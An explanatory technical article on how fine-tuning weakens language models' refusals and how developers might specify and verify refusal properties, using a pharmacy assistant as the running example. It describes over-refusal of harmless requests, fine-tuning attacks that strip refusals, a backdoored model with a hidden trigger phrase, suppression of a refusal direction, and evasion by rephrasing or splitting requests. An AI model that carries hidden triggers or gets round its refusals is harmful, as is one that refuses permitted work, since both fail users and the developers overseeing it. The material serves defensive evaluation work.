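# Verifying that fine-tuning preserves a language model's specified refusals

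## How fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals

Companies build chat assistants on large language models, which are programs that continue text, and train the assistants to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon. After release, a hospital may fine-tune a model to answer its patients' questions, a bank may fine-tune one for loan decisions, and the original developer may fine-tune its model to correct errors. Fine-tuning changes the numbers that determine the model's answers. Measurements since 2023 show that it often makes the model refuse less, even when nobody intended this and the new training data contained nothing harmful. Verifying that fine-tuning preserves refusals means establishing, by testing or by proof, that the model still refuses a stated set of requests afterward.

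An update is any change to a model's parameters after deployment, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Here, the base model is the model before the update and the updated model is the model after it, though many papers reserve "base model" for a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. A refusal specification describes the requests the model should refuse and gives the rule for deciding whether an answer counts as a refusal. The violation rate is the probability that the model fails to refuse a request drawn from those it should refuse. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model refuses a request it should answer.

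### Prompts, probabilities and decoding

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mathematically it is a function: it takes a prompt x and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The parameters, written θ, fix the function. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. To produce an answer, software picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the function again. The probability of a whole answer a = (a₁, …, aₖ) is therefore a product:

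p(a | x; θ) = p(a₁ | x; θ) · p(a₂ | x, a₁; θ) · … · p(aₖ | x, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁; θ)

Decoding is the rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt yields the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. Temperature 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding, and higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely.

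Under greedy decoding a model either refuses a given prompt or doesn't, but under sampling it refuses with some probability, and a user can ask again. If that probability is 95% on each attempt, the chance of at least one non-refusal in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a fine-tuned Llama model at temperature 0.7. When prompted for abuse aimed at Asian students, the model rebuked the user in one run and produced xenophobic remarks in another. Across the paper's Llama models, the average share of harmful requests fulfilled was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while temperature made no visible difference for the Mistral models.

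### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

A fine-tuning set consists of m examples, each with a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions), a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as finding the change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent to make the target answers more probable. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss L, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The update replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the step size. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Unless the examples include refusals, nothing in the loss rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

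Changing all the parameters of a large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4096 by 4096, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096, which makes 65,536 trainable numbers, one for every 256 in W. Their product BA is still 4096 by 4096, so it can change every entry of W, although the rank limits the change to eight independent directions. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that training less than 1% of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the new task. Training so few parameters can also be enough to remove refusals.

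### How refusals get into the parameters

After pretraining, the first phase of training on vast amounts of text, a model has little tendency to refuse requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the direct method, which is to fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model learns to respond to cues in the wording, and because some of those cues also occur in harmless questions, it refuses some of those too, which is called over-refusal. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The results are uneven. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complies with roughly 70% of the requests in a benchmark of clearly harmful requests, so further fine-tuning can remove few refusals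 from that model.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals because it can change the same parameters that produce them. Let R(θ) be the loss on refusal examples, which is low when the model gives refusals high probability. After one small step of fine-tuning on another task with loss L and learning rate η, R changes by approximately −η ∇R·∇L. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, ∇R·∇L is negative, so R rises and refusals become less probable. The first-order change is zero only when the gradients are perpendicular, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to keep them perpendicular.

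Studies of the networks' internals partly support this account. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with their instruction-trained successors. The locations where the networks store facts hardly changed. The "refusal direction", a vector in the network's internal state that separates harmful from harmless prompts, did change, as expected, since the later training largely creates it. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked a small set of such directions during fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the model complied with more attacks, harmful prompts activated these directions less, the directions rotated, and a growing share of each training update fell along them. That analysis used harmful training examples, so applying the mechanism to harmless data is a plausible extrapolation. Researchers also dispute whether safety occupies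 a separable part of a network at all.

Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from two harmless instruction datasets, replaced the human answers with the model's own, and fine-tuned as before. The loss of safety was a fraction of what it had been with the human answers. So most of the damage comes from training the model towards text it would not have written, rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. This fits the fact that the expected gradient at the start of training is exactly zero when the answers are sampled at temperature 1 from the model's own distribution.

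### Measured losses after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues first stated the problem clearly in October 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, using greedy decoding and the same system prompt. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. After fine-tuning on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. This share is related to the violation rate, but it can leave out answers that complied only in part.

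In the same paper, deliberate sabotage with a very small set of harmful training examples removed most of both models' refusals, and a set with nothing overtly harmful in it had a comparable effect. Refusals are therefore much harder to preserve against an attacker who is allowed to fine-tune the model than against a careless developer, and anyone who claims that refusals survive fine-tuning has to specify whether that includes deliberate attacks.

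Fraser and colleagues later studied fine-tuning on harmless data, repeating each run with five random seeds to account for chance. They trained 150 versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, mostly on Dolly and Alpaca, and measured the share of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that each version fulfilled. On the original datasets, this share rose substantially for every combination of model and data. Changing only the random seed could also shift the result. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during fine-tuning, and outsiders cannot separate their effect from that of the data.

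In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals across more subject areas. They trained four open models on harmless data, using LoRA for one epoch each time, and averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
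| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

*Change in average refusal rate after fine-tuning, in percentage points, as Seth and colleagues measured it.*

Fifteen of the sixteen fine-tuned models refuse less than before, but the variation between models is the more useful finding for a developer. Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% and barely changed Qwen3-4B's, so the subject of the training data predicts the damage poorly. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team is not a neutral party, because its software library offers repairs for this problem. Still, the large drops far exceed the seed effects that Fraser and colleagues saw.

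Fine-tuned models published by third parties show a smaller average loss of safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found them 4.9 points less safe on average than the instruct model. Most of that gap comes from the pretrained model, which never had the safety training (17.5 points lower), and a checkpoint called Aegis-SFT-DPO (14.2 points lower). Without them, the average loss is about 1.3 points, and one of the remaining six models is 6.2 points safer than the instruct model. Public fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety.

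The strongest evidence that harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets under four LoRA settings for five epochs, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. The share of harmful answers generally rose in the first two epochs and fell later. By the end, both 8B models were close to where they had started, and Qwen3-4B had fallen from 27.0% harmful answers to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. Only Llama-3.2-1B got worse on average.

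The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard, a model that judges whether an answer is harmful. An answer that engages with a bad request but contains nothing dangerous passes that test, even though it violates a refusal specification. They also measured compliance, which generally gave higher rates, and for Llama-3.2-1B the two measures often moved in opposite directions over the epochs. Llama Guard also failed on some Qwen models that had learned to answer everything with a single letter, because it marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. These results are a good reason to doubt any fixed figure for how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. It still isn't safe to assume that refusals survive an update, since enough models in every one of these studies lost some.

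### Testing and proving

All of these measurements are tests on a finite number of prompts. A proof covers every prompt that meets a stated condition, including prompts nobody has typed. Testing every possible prompt is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens.

Testing a model's refusals can miss important failures on prompts outside the test set. Seth and colleagues describe a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on adversarial prompts about fair lending, which was central to its job, the rate fell from 8.3% to zero. Someone can also create such a gap deliberately. Qi and colleagues built a model with a hidden trigger phrase. On their benchmark, it gave answers that received the worst grade to 4.2% of the plain requests, so a tester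 who didn't know the phrase would have found it fairly well behaved. When the phrase was added to the same requests, that share rose to 63.3%.

A checker is any procedure that can declare a property satisfied. In terms borrowed from logic, it is sound if it does so only when the property holds, and complete if it does so whenever the property holds. Suppose two bakers at a bakery label cakes "nut-free". The first labels only cakes from a kitchen that nuts have never entered. Her labels are sound but incomplete, because some cakes from the other kitchen also contain no nuts and go unlabeled. The second cuts a slice from each cake and labels the cake if he finds no nuts in the slice. His method is complete, because every nut-free cake passes, but it is unsound, because there may be nuts in the rest of the cake. The first baker's labels are therefore safer for a customer with a nut allergy.

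A refusal benchmark tests only a sample of requests, so a model can pass it and still fail on others. The benchmark can also show failures that did not happen, because the software that classifies answers as refusals makes mistakes. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so Seth and colleagues do not treat a higher refusal rate alone as certification.

A sound check that succeeds yields a certificate, a result that the stated property holds under stated assumptions. It doesn't apply outside those assumptions, so a certificate for greedy decoding guarantees nothing about sampling, and one for a fixed list of prompts guarantees nothing about paraphrases of them. A checker that never approves anything is also sound, but it is useless to a developer who needs to release a product. Suppose a developer has a base model whose refusals are acceptable and an updated model that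 does its new job better. What would the developer have to show about the updated model before releasing it?

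## Stating a refusal as a property that can be checked

The developer first has to write down what the model must refuse, precisely enough for a program to decide whether the model refused. Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant answers questions about storage, side effects and opening hours, but must refuse to change a prescribed dose. If a customer writes, "My label says one tablet a day. Change it to two," then "I can't change a prescribed dose. Please call your doctor" would be an acceptable answer, and "Done. Take two a day from now on" would not.

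Let S be the set of requests in the refusal specification and D its rule for recognising a refusal, called a refusal detector. D reads a request x and an answer y and returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. If f(x; θ) is the model's greedy answer to x, the simplest property is

D(x, f(x; θ)) = 1 for every x in S

This is a property of one model. Relational properties, which compare two models, build on it. The developer chooses S and D, and a poor choice of either undermines the result. S may leave out wording that customers use, and D may accept an answer that isn't a refusal.

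### What counts as refusing

People don't fully agree on what a refusal is. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives guidelines for labelling answers by hand. An answer is a refusal if the assistant declines the user's main request, openly or by implication. It is not a refusal if the assistant attempts the task, even with warnings, or reports that the task is impossible. Three of the researchers labelled the same 50 answers under these guidelines, and each pair agreed on 82% to 90% of the answers.

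The guidelines also give some odd results for the pharmacy. "I have no access to prescription records" doesn't count as a refusal because it reports that the request is impossible, although the pharmacy would probably be content with it. "Two should be fine, but check with your doctor" counts as compliance with an added warning.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses a finer rubric with four types of refusal (direct, redirecting, selective and correcting) and five types of compliance, including answers with a disclaimer and wrong answers. Counting wrong answers as compliance suits the pharmacy, because an assistant that replies "take three" has still changed the dose. A language model and human reviewers agreed closely when they applied this rubric to 100 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.934, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement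 expected by chance.

### Four kinds of detector

If a refusal detector labels compliance as refusal, the check can approve a model that violates the specification, which makes the check unsound. Overlooking a refusal may make the check reject a model that meets the specification, which wastes work but doesn't cause it to approve a bad one.

**Keyword lists** need the least compute of any refusal detector. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They noted that this works for memorised refusals but can't show whether an answer is coherent or harmful, so they had a second model judge harmfulness. Such a list would also count "I'm sorry your back still hurts. Take two a day." as a refusal, even though it gives the user a dose.

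Howard and colleagues matched only the opening of the answer, which avoids some of these errors, and built a separate list of refusal openings for each of seven models. They started with common openings, looked for refusals that these missed, and added a new opening if at least 98% of the answers that began with it were refusals. Measured against a panel of three judge models, the finished lists still missed 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's greedy refusals and 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's. In 263 of the 715 misses across all seven models, the model deflected the request, in 188 it pushed back, and in 181 it refused outright in words that weren't on the list. Another 29 answers began by complying and never declined, so the panel was probably wrong to count them as refusals.

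Wording also changes with the decoding settings. Howard and colleagues took the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, sampled ten answers to each at three temperatures, and sorted the answers by form.

| Answer | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with an opening on the list | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
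| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Gibberish or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

*Sampled answers of Qwen2.5-7B to harmful prompts that it refuses under greedy decoding. The second row adds up three of the categories that Howard and colleagues report.*

A developer who relied on the list would conclude that refusals fell by 25 percentage points between temperatures 1.0 and 2.0. According to the panel, they fell by about 3, from 95.6% to 92.5%. Fine-tuning could cause the same error. If the pharmacy trains its assistant to sound warmer and the refusal becomes "Let's ask your doctor about that", the list will count the refusal as lost even though the assistant still refuses.

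**Summed probabilities** avoid generating an answer at all. The developer fixes a set R of refusal sentences and adds up the probability that the model gives each of them:

P_R(x; θ) = Σ p(r | x; θ), summed over all r in R

The program computes each term with the product formula for the probability of an answer. If every r is a complete answer that refuses, including the token that ends it, then P_R can't exceed the true probability of refusing. A value of 0.999 would therefore prove that the model violates the specification on this prompt with probability at most 0.001 when the software samples at temperature 1 and discards no tokens. The bound is usually weak because a model can refuse in thousands of ways, and the probability of refusing is spread across them. Using only the openings of refusals raises the total but invalidates the proof, because an answer can open with "I can't change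 your prescription" and then recommend two tablets.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a summed probability to track Qwen2.5-1.5B through safety training. The probability of refusing ordinary prompts, such as one asking how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. A test under greedy decoding would probably have missed this, because it selects only the most likely token at each step. This sensitivity is the main practical reason to use summed probabilities.

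The shortest version uses a single opening. Habibi and colleagues measured log p("I can't" | x) in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, combining both apostrophe characters. They ran the model on 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled each response. The model refused 3,516 prompts, and about 88% of those refusals began with this opening, but the score reached an AUROC of only 0.764 on a balanced validation sample. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score therefore put about one pair in four in the wrong order, which is too many for a decision about a single prompt.

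The same team's fine-tuning experiment shows how an update can distort this kind of score. They trained the model on 200 examples and began every refusal with "I can't provide this" to match the phrase they were measuring. The average probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts rose from 63.1% to 98.3%. A judge model that read the answers to a smaller set of prompts found that refusals rose from 74% to 97%. Refusals did increase, but some of the larger rise in the probability of "I can't" probably reflects a change in wording. A detector is more trustworthy if nobody has trained the model on the exact words the detector looks for.

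**Judge models** read the request and the whole answer and return a label. They handle unfamiliar wording much better than lists do. Howard and colleagues compared the majority vote of three judges (WildGuard, Shieldstral-3B and Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen) with the majority vote of their human annotators. The two votes matched on 45 of 50 answers. The judges labelled 25 answers as refusals, and most of the annotators disagreed on five of them. These were the only errors, and errors of this kind make a check unsound. Two of the five answers declined requests for fictional information, namely Sherlock Holmes's medical records and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland.

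These errors are less serious than they look, because they all occurred on answers that split the human annotators two to one. The panel agreed with the annotators on all 39 answers where they were unanimous. WildGuard alone scored higher than the panel, with 48 of 50, but 50 answers are too few to establish a real difference between them. A judge is also hard to include in a proof, because it is itself a neural network with billions of parameters, and a proof about its verdict would have to cover both the judge and the model.

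**Probes** read the model's internal state. While a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Let h be the vector at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe computes

s(x) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the developer fits w and b on labelled examples. Howard and colleagues fitted one probe per model on 1,000 prompts and tested it on 500 others. It predicted whether the greedy answer would be a refusal, before the model had produced a word, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. Qwen2.5-7B's probe has just 3,585 parameters.

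The figures are impressive, but they measure agreement with WildGuard's labels on prompts from a single collection, so the probe may reproduce WildGuard's mistakes. Asif and Amiri also found that the directions associated with refusal rotate during fine-tuning on harmful examples, so a probe fitted to the base model could give wrong readings on the updated one. The developer can refit the probe, but that requires labelling the updated model's answers, which the probe was meant to avoid. Probes are still attractive for formal work because a bound on a linear function of activations is far easier to compute than a bound on a judge's assessment of a paragraph.

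### One refusal direction or several

A probe's weights w define a direction in the space of activations. If refusal depended on one direction alone, verification would become much simpler, because the developer could ask whether a single number stays above a threshold. Arditi and colleagues gave this idea its best-known support. They averaged the activations on harmful instructions, averaged them again on harmless ones, and subtracted:

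r = (mean of h on harmful prompts) − (mean of h on harmless prompts)

In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, suppressing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of dangerous requests, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks that a language model can't perform. The directions differed. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them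 had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The style of the refusal varied with the direction added, and could be a moral objection, a professional disclaimer or a claim not to understand.

The evidence for this shared effect is weaker than it first appears, because in the main comparison the team steered most of the models so strongly that they refused nearly everything, and any two directions look alike at that point. Qwen-7B was also an exception, since adding its direction for incomplete questions left its refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 50%. Suppressing the safety direction left a refusal rate of roughly 30% to 50% on the categories unrelated to safety, which suggests that refusal has more than one component.

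In the pharmacy example, the developer should at least compute the monitored direction from dose-change requests. Refusing to alter a prescription is more like declining to give professional advice than declining to explain a weapon. If the direction is computed from a standard set of dangerous requests instead, the dose refusal could weaken without any change in the monitored number.

### Decoding is part of the property

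A specification also has to state how the software chooses tokens, because this can affect the refusal rate. Howard and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refuses 91.0% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, under greedy decoding and 88.6% under sampling at temperature 2.0. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 92.0% and 86.3%. Gemma-4-12B refuses 95.0% under both methods.

These averages don't show what happens when a user asks repeatedly. The researchers pooled three test sets, took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, and sampled ten answers to each. At temperature 2.0, Gemma-4-12B gave at least one coherent non-refusal to 14.5% of these prompts, even though its average on JailbreakBench hadn't changed. The share was 25.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 38.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. Temperature 2.0 is extreme, but even at temperature 1.0 the share for Qwen2.5-7B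 was 17.2%.

If the software can sample any token, it is also impossible for a model to satisfy a specification such as "the assistant never approves a second tablet". Language models compute their probabilities with softmax, which gives every token a probability greater than zero, so any finite answer is possible in principle. The developer has to allow a small probability ε of a violation, use greedy decoding, or have the software discard improbable tokens. The default settings for Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, keep at most 20 candidates at each step. A statement about refusals should therefore give the temperature and the rule for discarding tokens, along with the system prompt and the maximum length of an answer.

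### Finite lists and neighbourhoods

With a detector and a decoding rule in hand, the developer can decide which prompts and answers the property covers. The least expressive option is a finite list of forbidden pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), with the condition

p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n

The program can calculate each probability in one pass through the network, so the check is exact apart from rounding errors. It needs no detector because the forbidden answers are listed. For example, the pharmacy might forbid answering the customer's message with "Done. Take two a day from now on." The updated model can pass the check and still answer "Sure, two is fine", which isn't on the list.

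The developer can list acceptable refusals instead of bad answers, and require the summed probability of those refusals to be at least 1 − ε. The property then covers every bad answer to a given prompt, including answers nobody thought of. It still covers only the listed prompts, so it may not hold if a customer adds "please" to one of them.

A neighbourhood extends the property to all inputs close to a given prompt x₀:

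D(x, f(x; θ)) = 1 for every x in N(x₀)

One way to define N(x₀) is by permitted edits. Suppose the customer's message has twelve words and the developer allows five substitutes for each. Counting the original word, each position has six options, so there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, versions of the message. Running the model on all of them would take far too much computation for one request, so a proof would have to cover many at once by bounding the network's output over the whole set.

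Another definition uses embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens before any further calculation. N(x₀) then contains every input whose embeddings differ from those of x₀ by at most δ in each coordinate. This suits the continuous mathematics of neural networks, but the region is hard to interpret because most points in it correspond to no text. If δ is small, the original sentence may be the only one in the region.

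Both definitions miss paraphrases that share few or no words with the original message. "One isn't doing much. Put me down for another at bedtime" is a request for the same change but has almost no words in common with the original, and a Spanish translation has none. A neighbourhood large enough to include these paraphrases can also include messages that should be answered, because small edits can change the meaning. "Can I take two?" is about the dose, while "Can I take it at two?" is about the time of day and should be answered, so the property can't require a refusal throughout a neighbourhood that contains both.

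### Averages over a distribution

Paraphrases and translations are easier to include if the developer describes how often requests occur instead of how close they are to each other. Let Q be a probability distribution over dose-change requests, perhaps drawn from last year's customer messages. The specification then limits the violation rate:

Pr[D(x, y) = 0] ≤ ε, where x comes from Q and y from the model's answers to x

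A refusal benchmark estimates this property, using its own prompts in place of Q. The property covers bedtime tablets and Spanish messages to the extent that customers send them, and it works with sampling at any temperature. The number of prompts needed for an estimate depends on ε.

A model can meet a limit on its average failure rate even if all its failures fall on one group. If 1% of the requests in Q are in Spanish and ε is 1%, a model that grants every Spanish request and refuses all the others passes. The developer can set a separate limit for each language, or for each group that matters, but only for groups identified in advance. The average also applies only while people keep making requests like last year's messages, which Q describes. It doesn't cover someone who wants a larger dose and tries new wordings until one works.

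The average covers a much wider region than the neighbourhood property, but it allows some failures, whereas the neighbourhood property allows none within its small region. The two coincide only when ε is zero, because then every request with positive probability under Q must produce a refusal.

### Sequences and conversations

So far D has judged an answer as a unit, in response to a single prompt. Some failures depend on order. Consider the answer "I can't change your prescription. That said, two a day would be fine." A detector that reads only the opening calls this a refusal. Logicians describe such cases with temporal properties, which treat a text as a sequence of steps and state what may happen when. They write G for "at every step from now on" and F for "at some step from now on". The pharmacy's rule might be

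G (asked → G ¬new dose)

In words, once the customer has asked for a change, the assistant at no later point states a dose that differs from the label.

A simple monitor with three states can enforce this while reading the text from left to right. It starts in *clear* and moves to *asked* when the customer requests a change. If the assistant then states a new dose, the monitor moves to *violated* and stays there, even if the assistant later apologizes. The sentence "I can't change your prescription" leaves the monitor in *asked*, and "two a day would be fine" moves it to *violated*.

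This rule is what logicians call a safety property, a technical term that has nothing to do with danger. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that guarantees the violation, whatever follows. Every violation therefore occurs at a definite token. Software can stop the answer there, and to prove the property, one only has to show that the model can't reach such a token.

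"The assistant eventually refers the customer to a doctor", or F referral, is instead a liveness property. No finite beginning of an answer can violate it, because the assistant might still make a referral later. Real answers have a maximum length, and if the rule requires a referral within 200 tokens, any violation is clear by the 200th token, so the rule is a safety property again.

Published measurements give little information about how often models refuse and then comply. Howard and colleagues looked for the reverse pattern, an answer that opens as if complying and then declines. They found 31 cases among 8,512 greedy refusals, and in 29 of them the model declined before giving any of the requested content. But their answers stopped after 128 tokens, and the continuations that Habibi and colleagues judged after fine-tuning stopped after 30, so both studies would have missed compliance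 that began later.

A customer can also split the request over several messages. She asks for the highest dose doctors normally prescribe, then how many of her tablets that would be, then for a schedule for tomorrow. None of these messages asks the assistant to change her dose, so a specification that checks one prompt at a time would allow all of them. The monitor above fails too, because no message contains the request that would move it out of *clear*. The developer has to drop the trigger and require G ¬new dose, which means the assistant never states a schedule that differs from the label, whatever the customer has said. This is a better rule for the pharmacy, though it now restricts what the assistant says and no longer mentions refusing.

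Temporal properties can express all four failures: paraphrase, translation, late compliance and the split request. However, checking them is only as reliable as the labels assigned to the text. Whatever assigns those labels must recognise that "double up tonight" gives a new dose, which requires knowing what the medicine's own label says. When outputs are sampled, the formula must also limit the probability of a violation, which probabilistic temporal logic can express.

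### Whether a proof about a stand-in is worth having

The most serious objection to these properties is that none of them is defined in terms of harm. Whether a request is harmful depends on who is asking and why, and on standards that change, and nobody has a formula for it. The developer therefore replaces "harmful request" with a list, a neighbourhood or a distribution, and "refusal" with a detector, and a proof covers only those substitutes. Habibi and colleagues make a similar point about testing, noting that a model that refuses every harmful prompt in a set may comply with rephrased versions, and that a model that answers some of them may do so responsibly.

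The error from the detector can at least be written down. An answer that violates the real rule is either one that the detector catches or one that it wrongly labels as a refusal, so

true violation rate ≤ Pr[D = 0] + Pr[D = 1 and the answer is not a refusal]

Suppose the pharmacy has proved that the first term is at most 0.1%, but its judge model mislabels 2% of all answers as refusals. It can then claim only that the violation rate is at most 2.1%, and nearly all of that bound comes from the judge's errors. A stronger proof would barely lower this bound until the judge improved. The second term also has to be estimated from samples labelled by people, so that part of the guarantee is statistical even if the rest is proved. The judge's error rate can also change after an update if the new model phrases its answers differently.

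No such calculation exists for the choice of requests. If Q leaves out a kind of request, the proof doesn't show the omission. The objection is therefore correct about any claim that a model is safe, and a certificate for a refusal specification shouldn't be described as proof that the model is safe.

The objection that a checkable property is only a stand-in for what the developer meant is much less damaging to the claim that an update preserved certain refusals. A pharmacy, for example, doesn't need a theory of harm to know that its assistant mustn't change doses, because company policy settles that. If the old assistant refused 500 recorded requests for a larger dose and the new one grants 40 of them, the new one is defective under any reasonable definition of harm. Software engineers use the same kind of narrow check when they require a program to keep passing its old tests after every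 change, even though nobody believes the tests define correctness. The stand-in is less likely to differ from what the developer meant when the set of requests is small and concrete, so this argument is persuasive for dose changes but much less so for "requests that could help a criminal".

### Over-refusal as a second condition

Refusing every message would satisfy all the refusal properties described so far, just as it would earn a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. The specification therefore needs a second set of requests, B, which the model should answer, and a limit on how often it refuses them:

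Pr[D(x, y) = 1] ≤ δ, where x comes from B

For the pharmacy, B should include questions that resemble ones about dose changes, such as "What dose did my doctor prescribe?" and "Can I take my second tablet with food?" Questions about opening hours are too easy to be very informative.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests tend to rise together. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a Python process". The team again attributes this to overlapping gradients. The network's outputs on the two kinds of prompt had similar gradients throughout training, which they say caused refusals learned on harmful prompts to carry over to the harmless ones.

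Habibi and colleagues' fine-tuning had the same side effect, even though half of its 200 examples were harmless requests with proper answers. A judge model assessed the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The reported precision and recall imply that refusals rose from 74 to 97 on the harmful prompts and from 4 to 38 on the harmless ones. This update would have counted as a clear improvement under a specification that covered only the harmful prompts.

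Released models also differ widely on the second condition. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones, and Howard and colleagues tested models on both sets using greedy decoding.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 73% |
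| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% |

*Share of each half of JailbreakBench under greedy decoding, as the three-judge panel labelled the answers.*

The three models that refuse the most harmful requests answer fewer than three quarters of the benign ones. But the trade-off isn't fixed. Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-E4B refuse equally many harmful requests but differ by 16 points on benign ones. The panel tends to label too many answers as refusals, which may make the results in the right-hand column look somewhat worse than they are.

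A more drastic case is SafeDecoding, which uses a second, safety-trained model to steer the first two tokens of each answer. On Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2.0, it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 86.3% to 99.7% but cut the answer rate for benign ones from 88.1% to 33.9%. Howard and colleagues had to use the safety-trained model from the older Llama 3, which may explain some of the drop in benign answers.

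Limiting refusals doesn't ensure useful answers, because a model that replies to everything with gibberish refuses nothing. Howard and colleagues therefore count incoherent text as a failure on both halves of the test. The pharmacy would probably also run an ordinary accuracy test on the questions in B.

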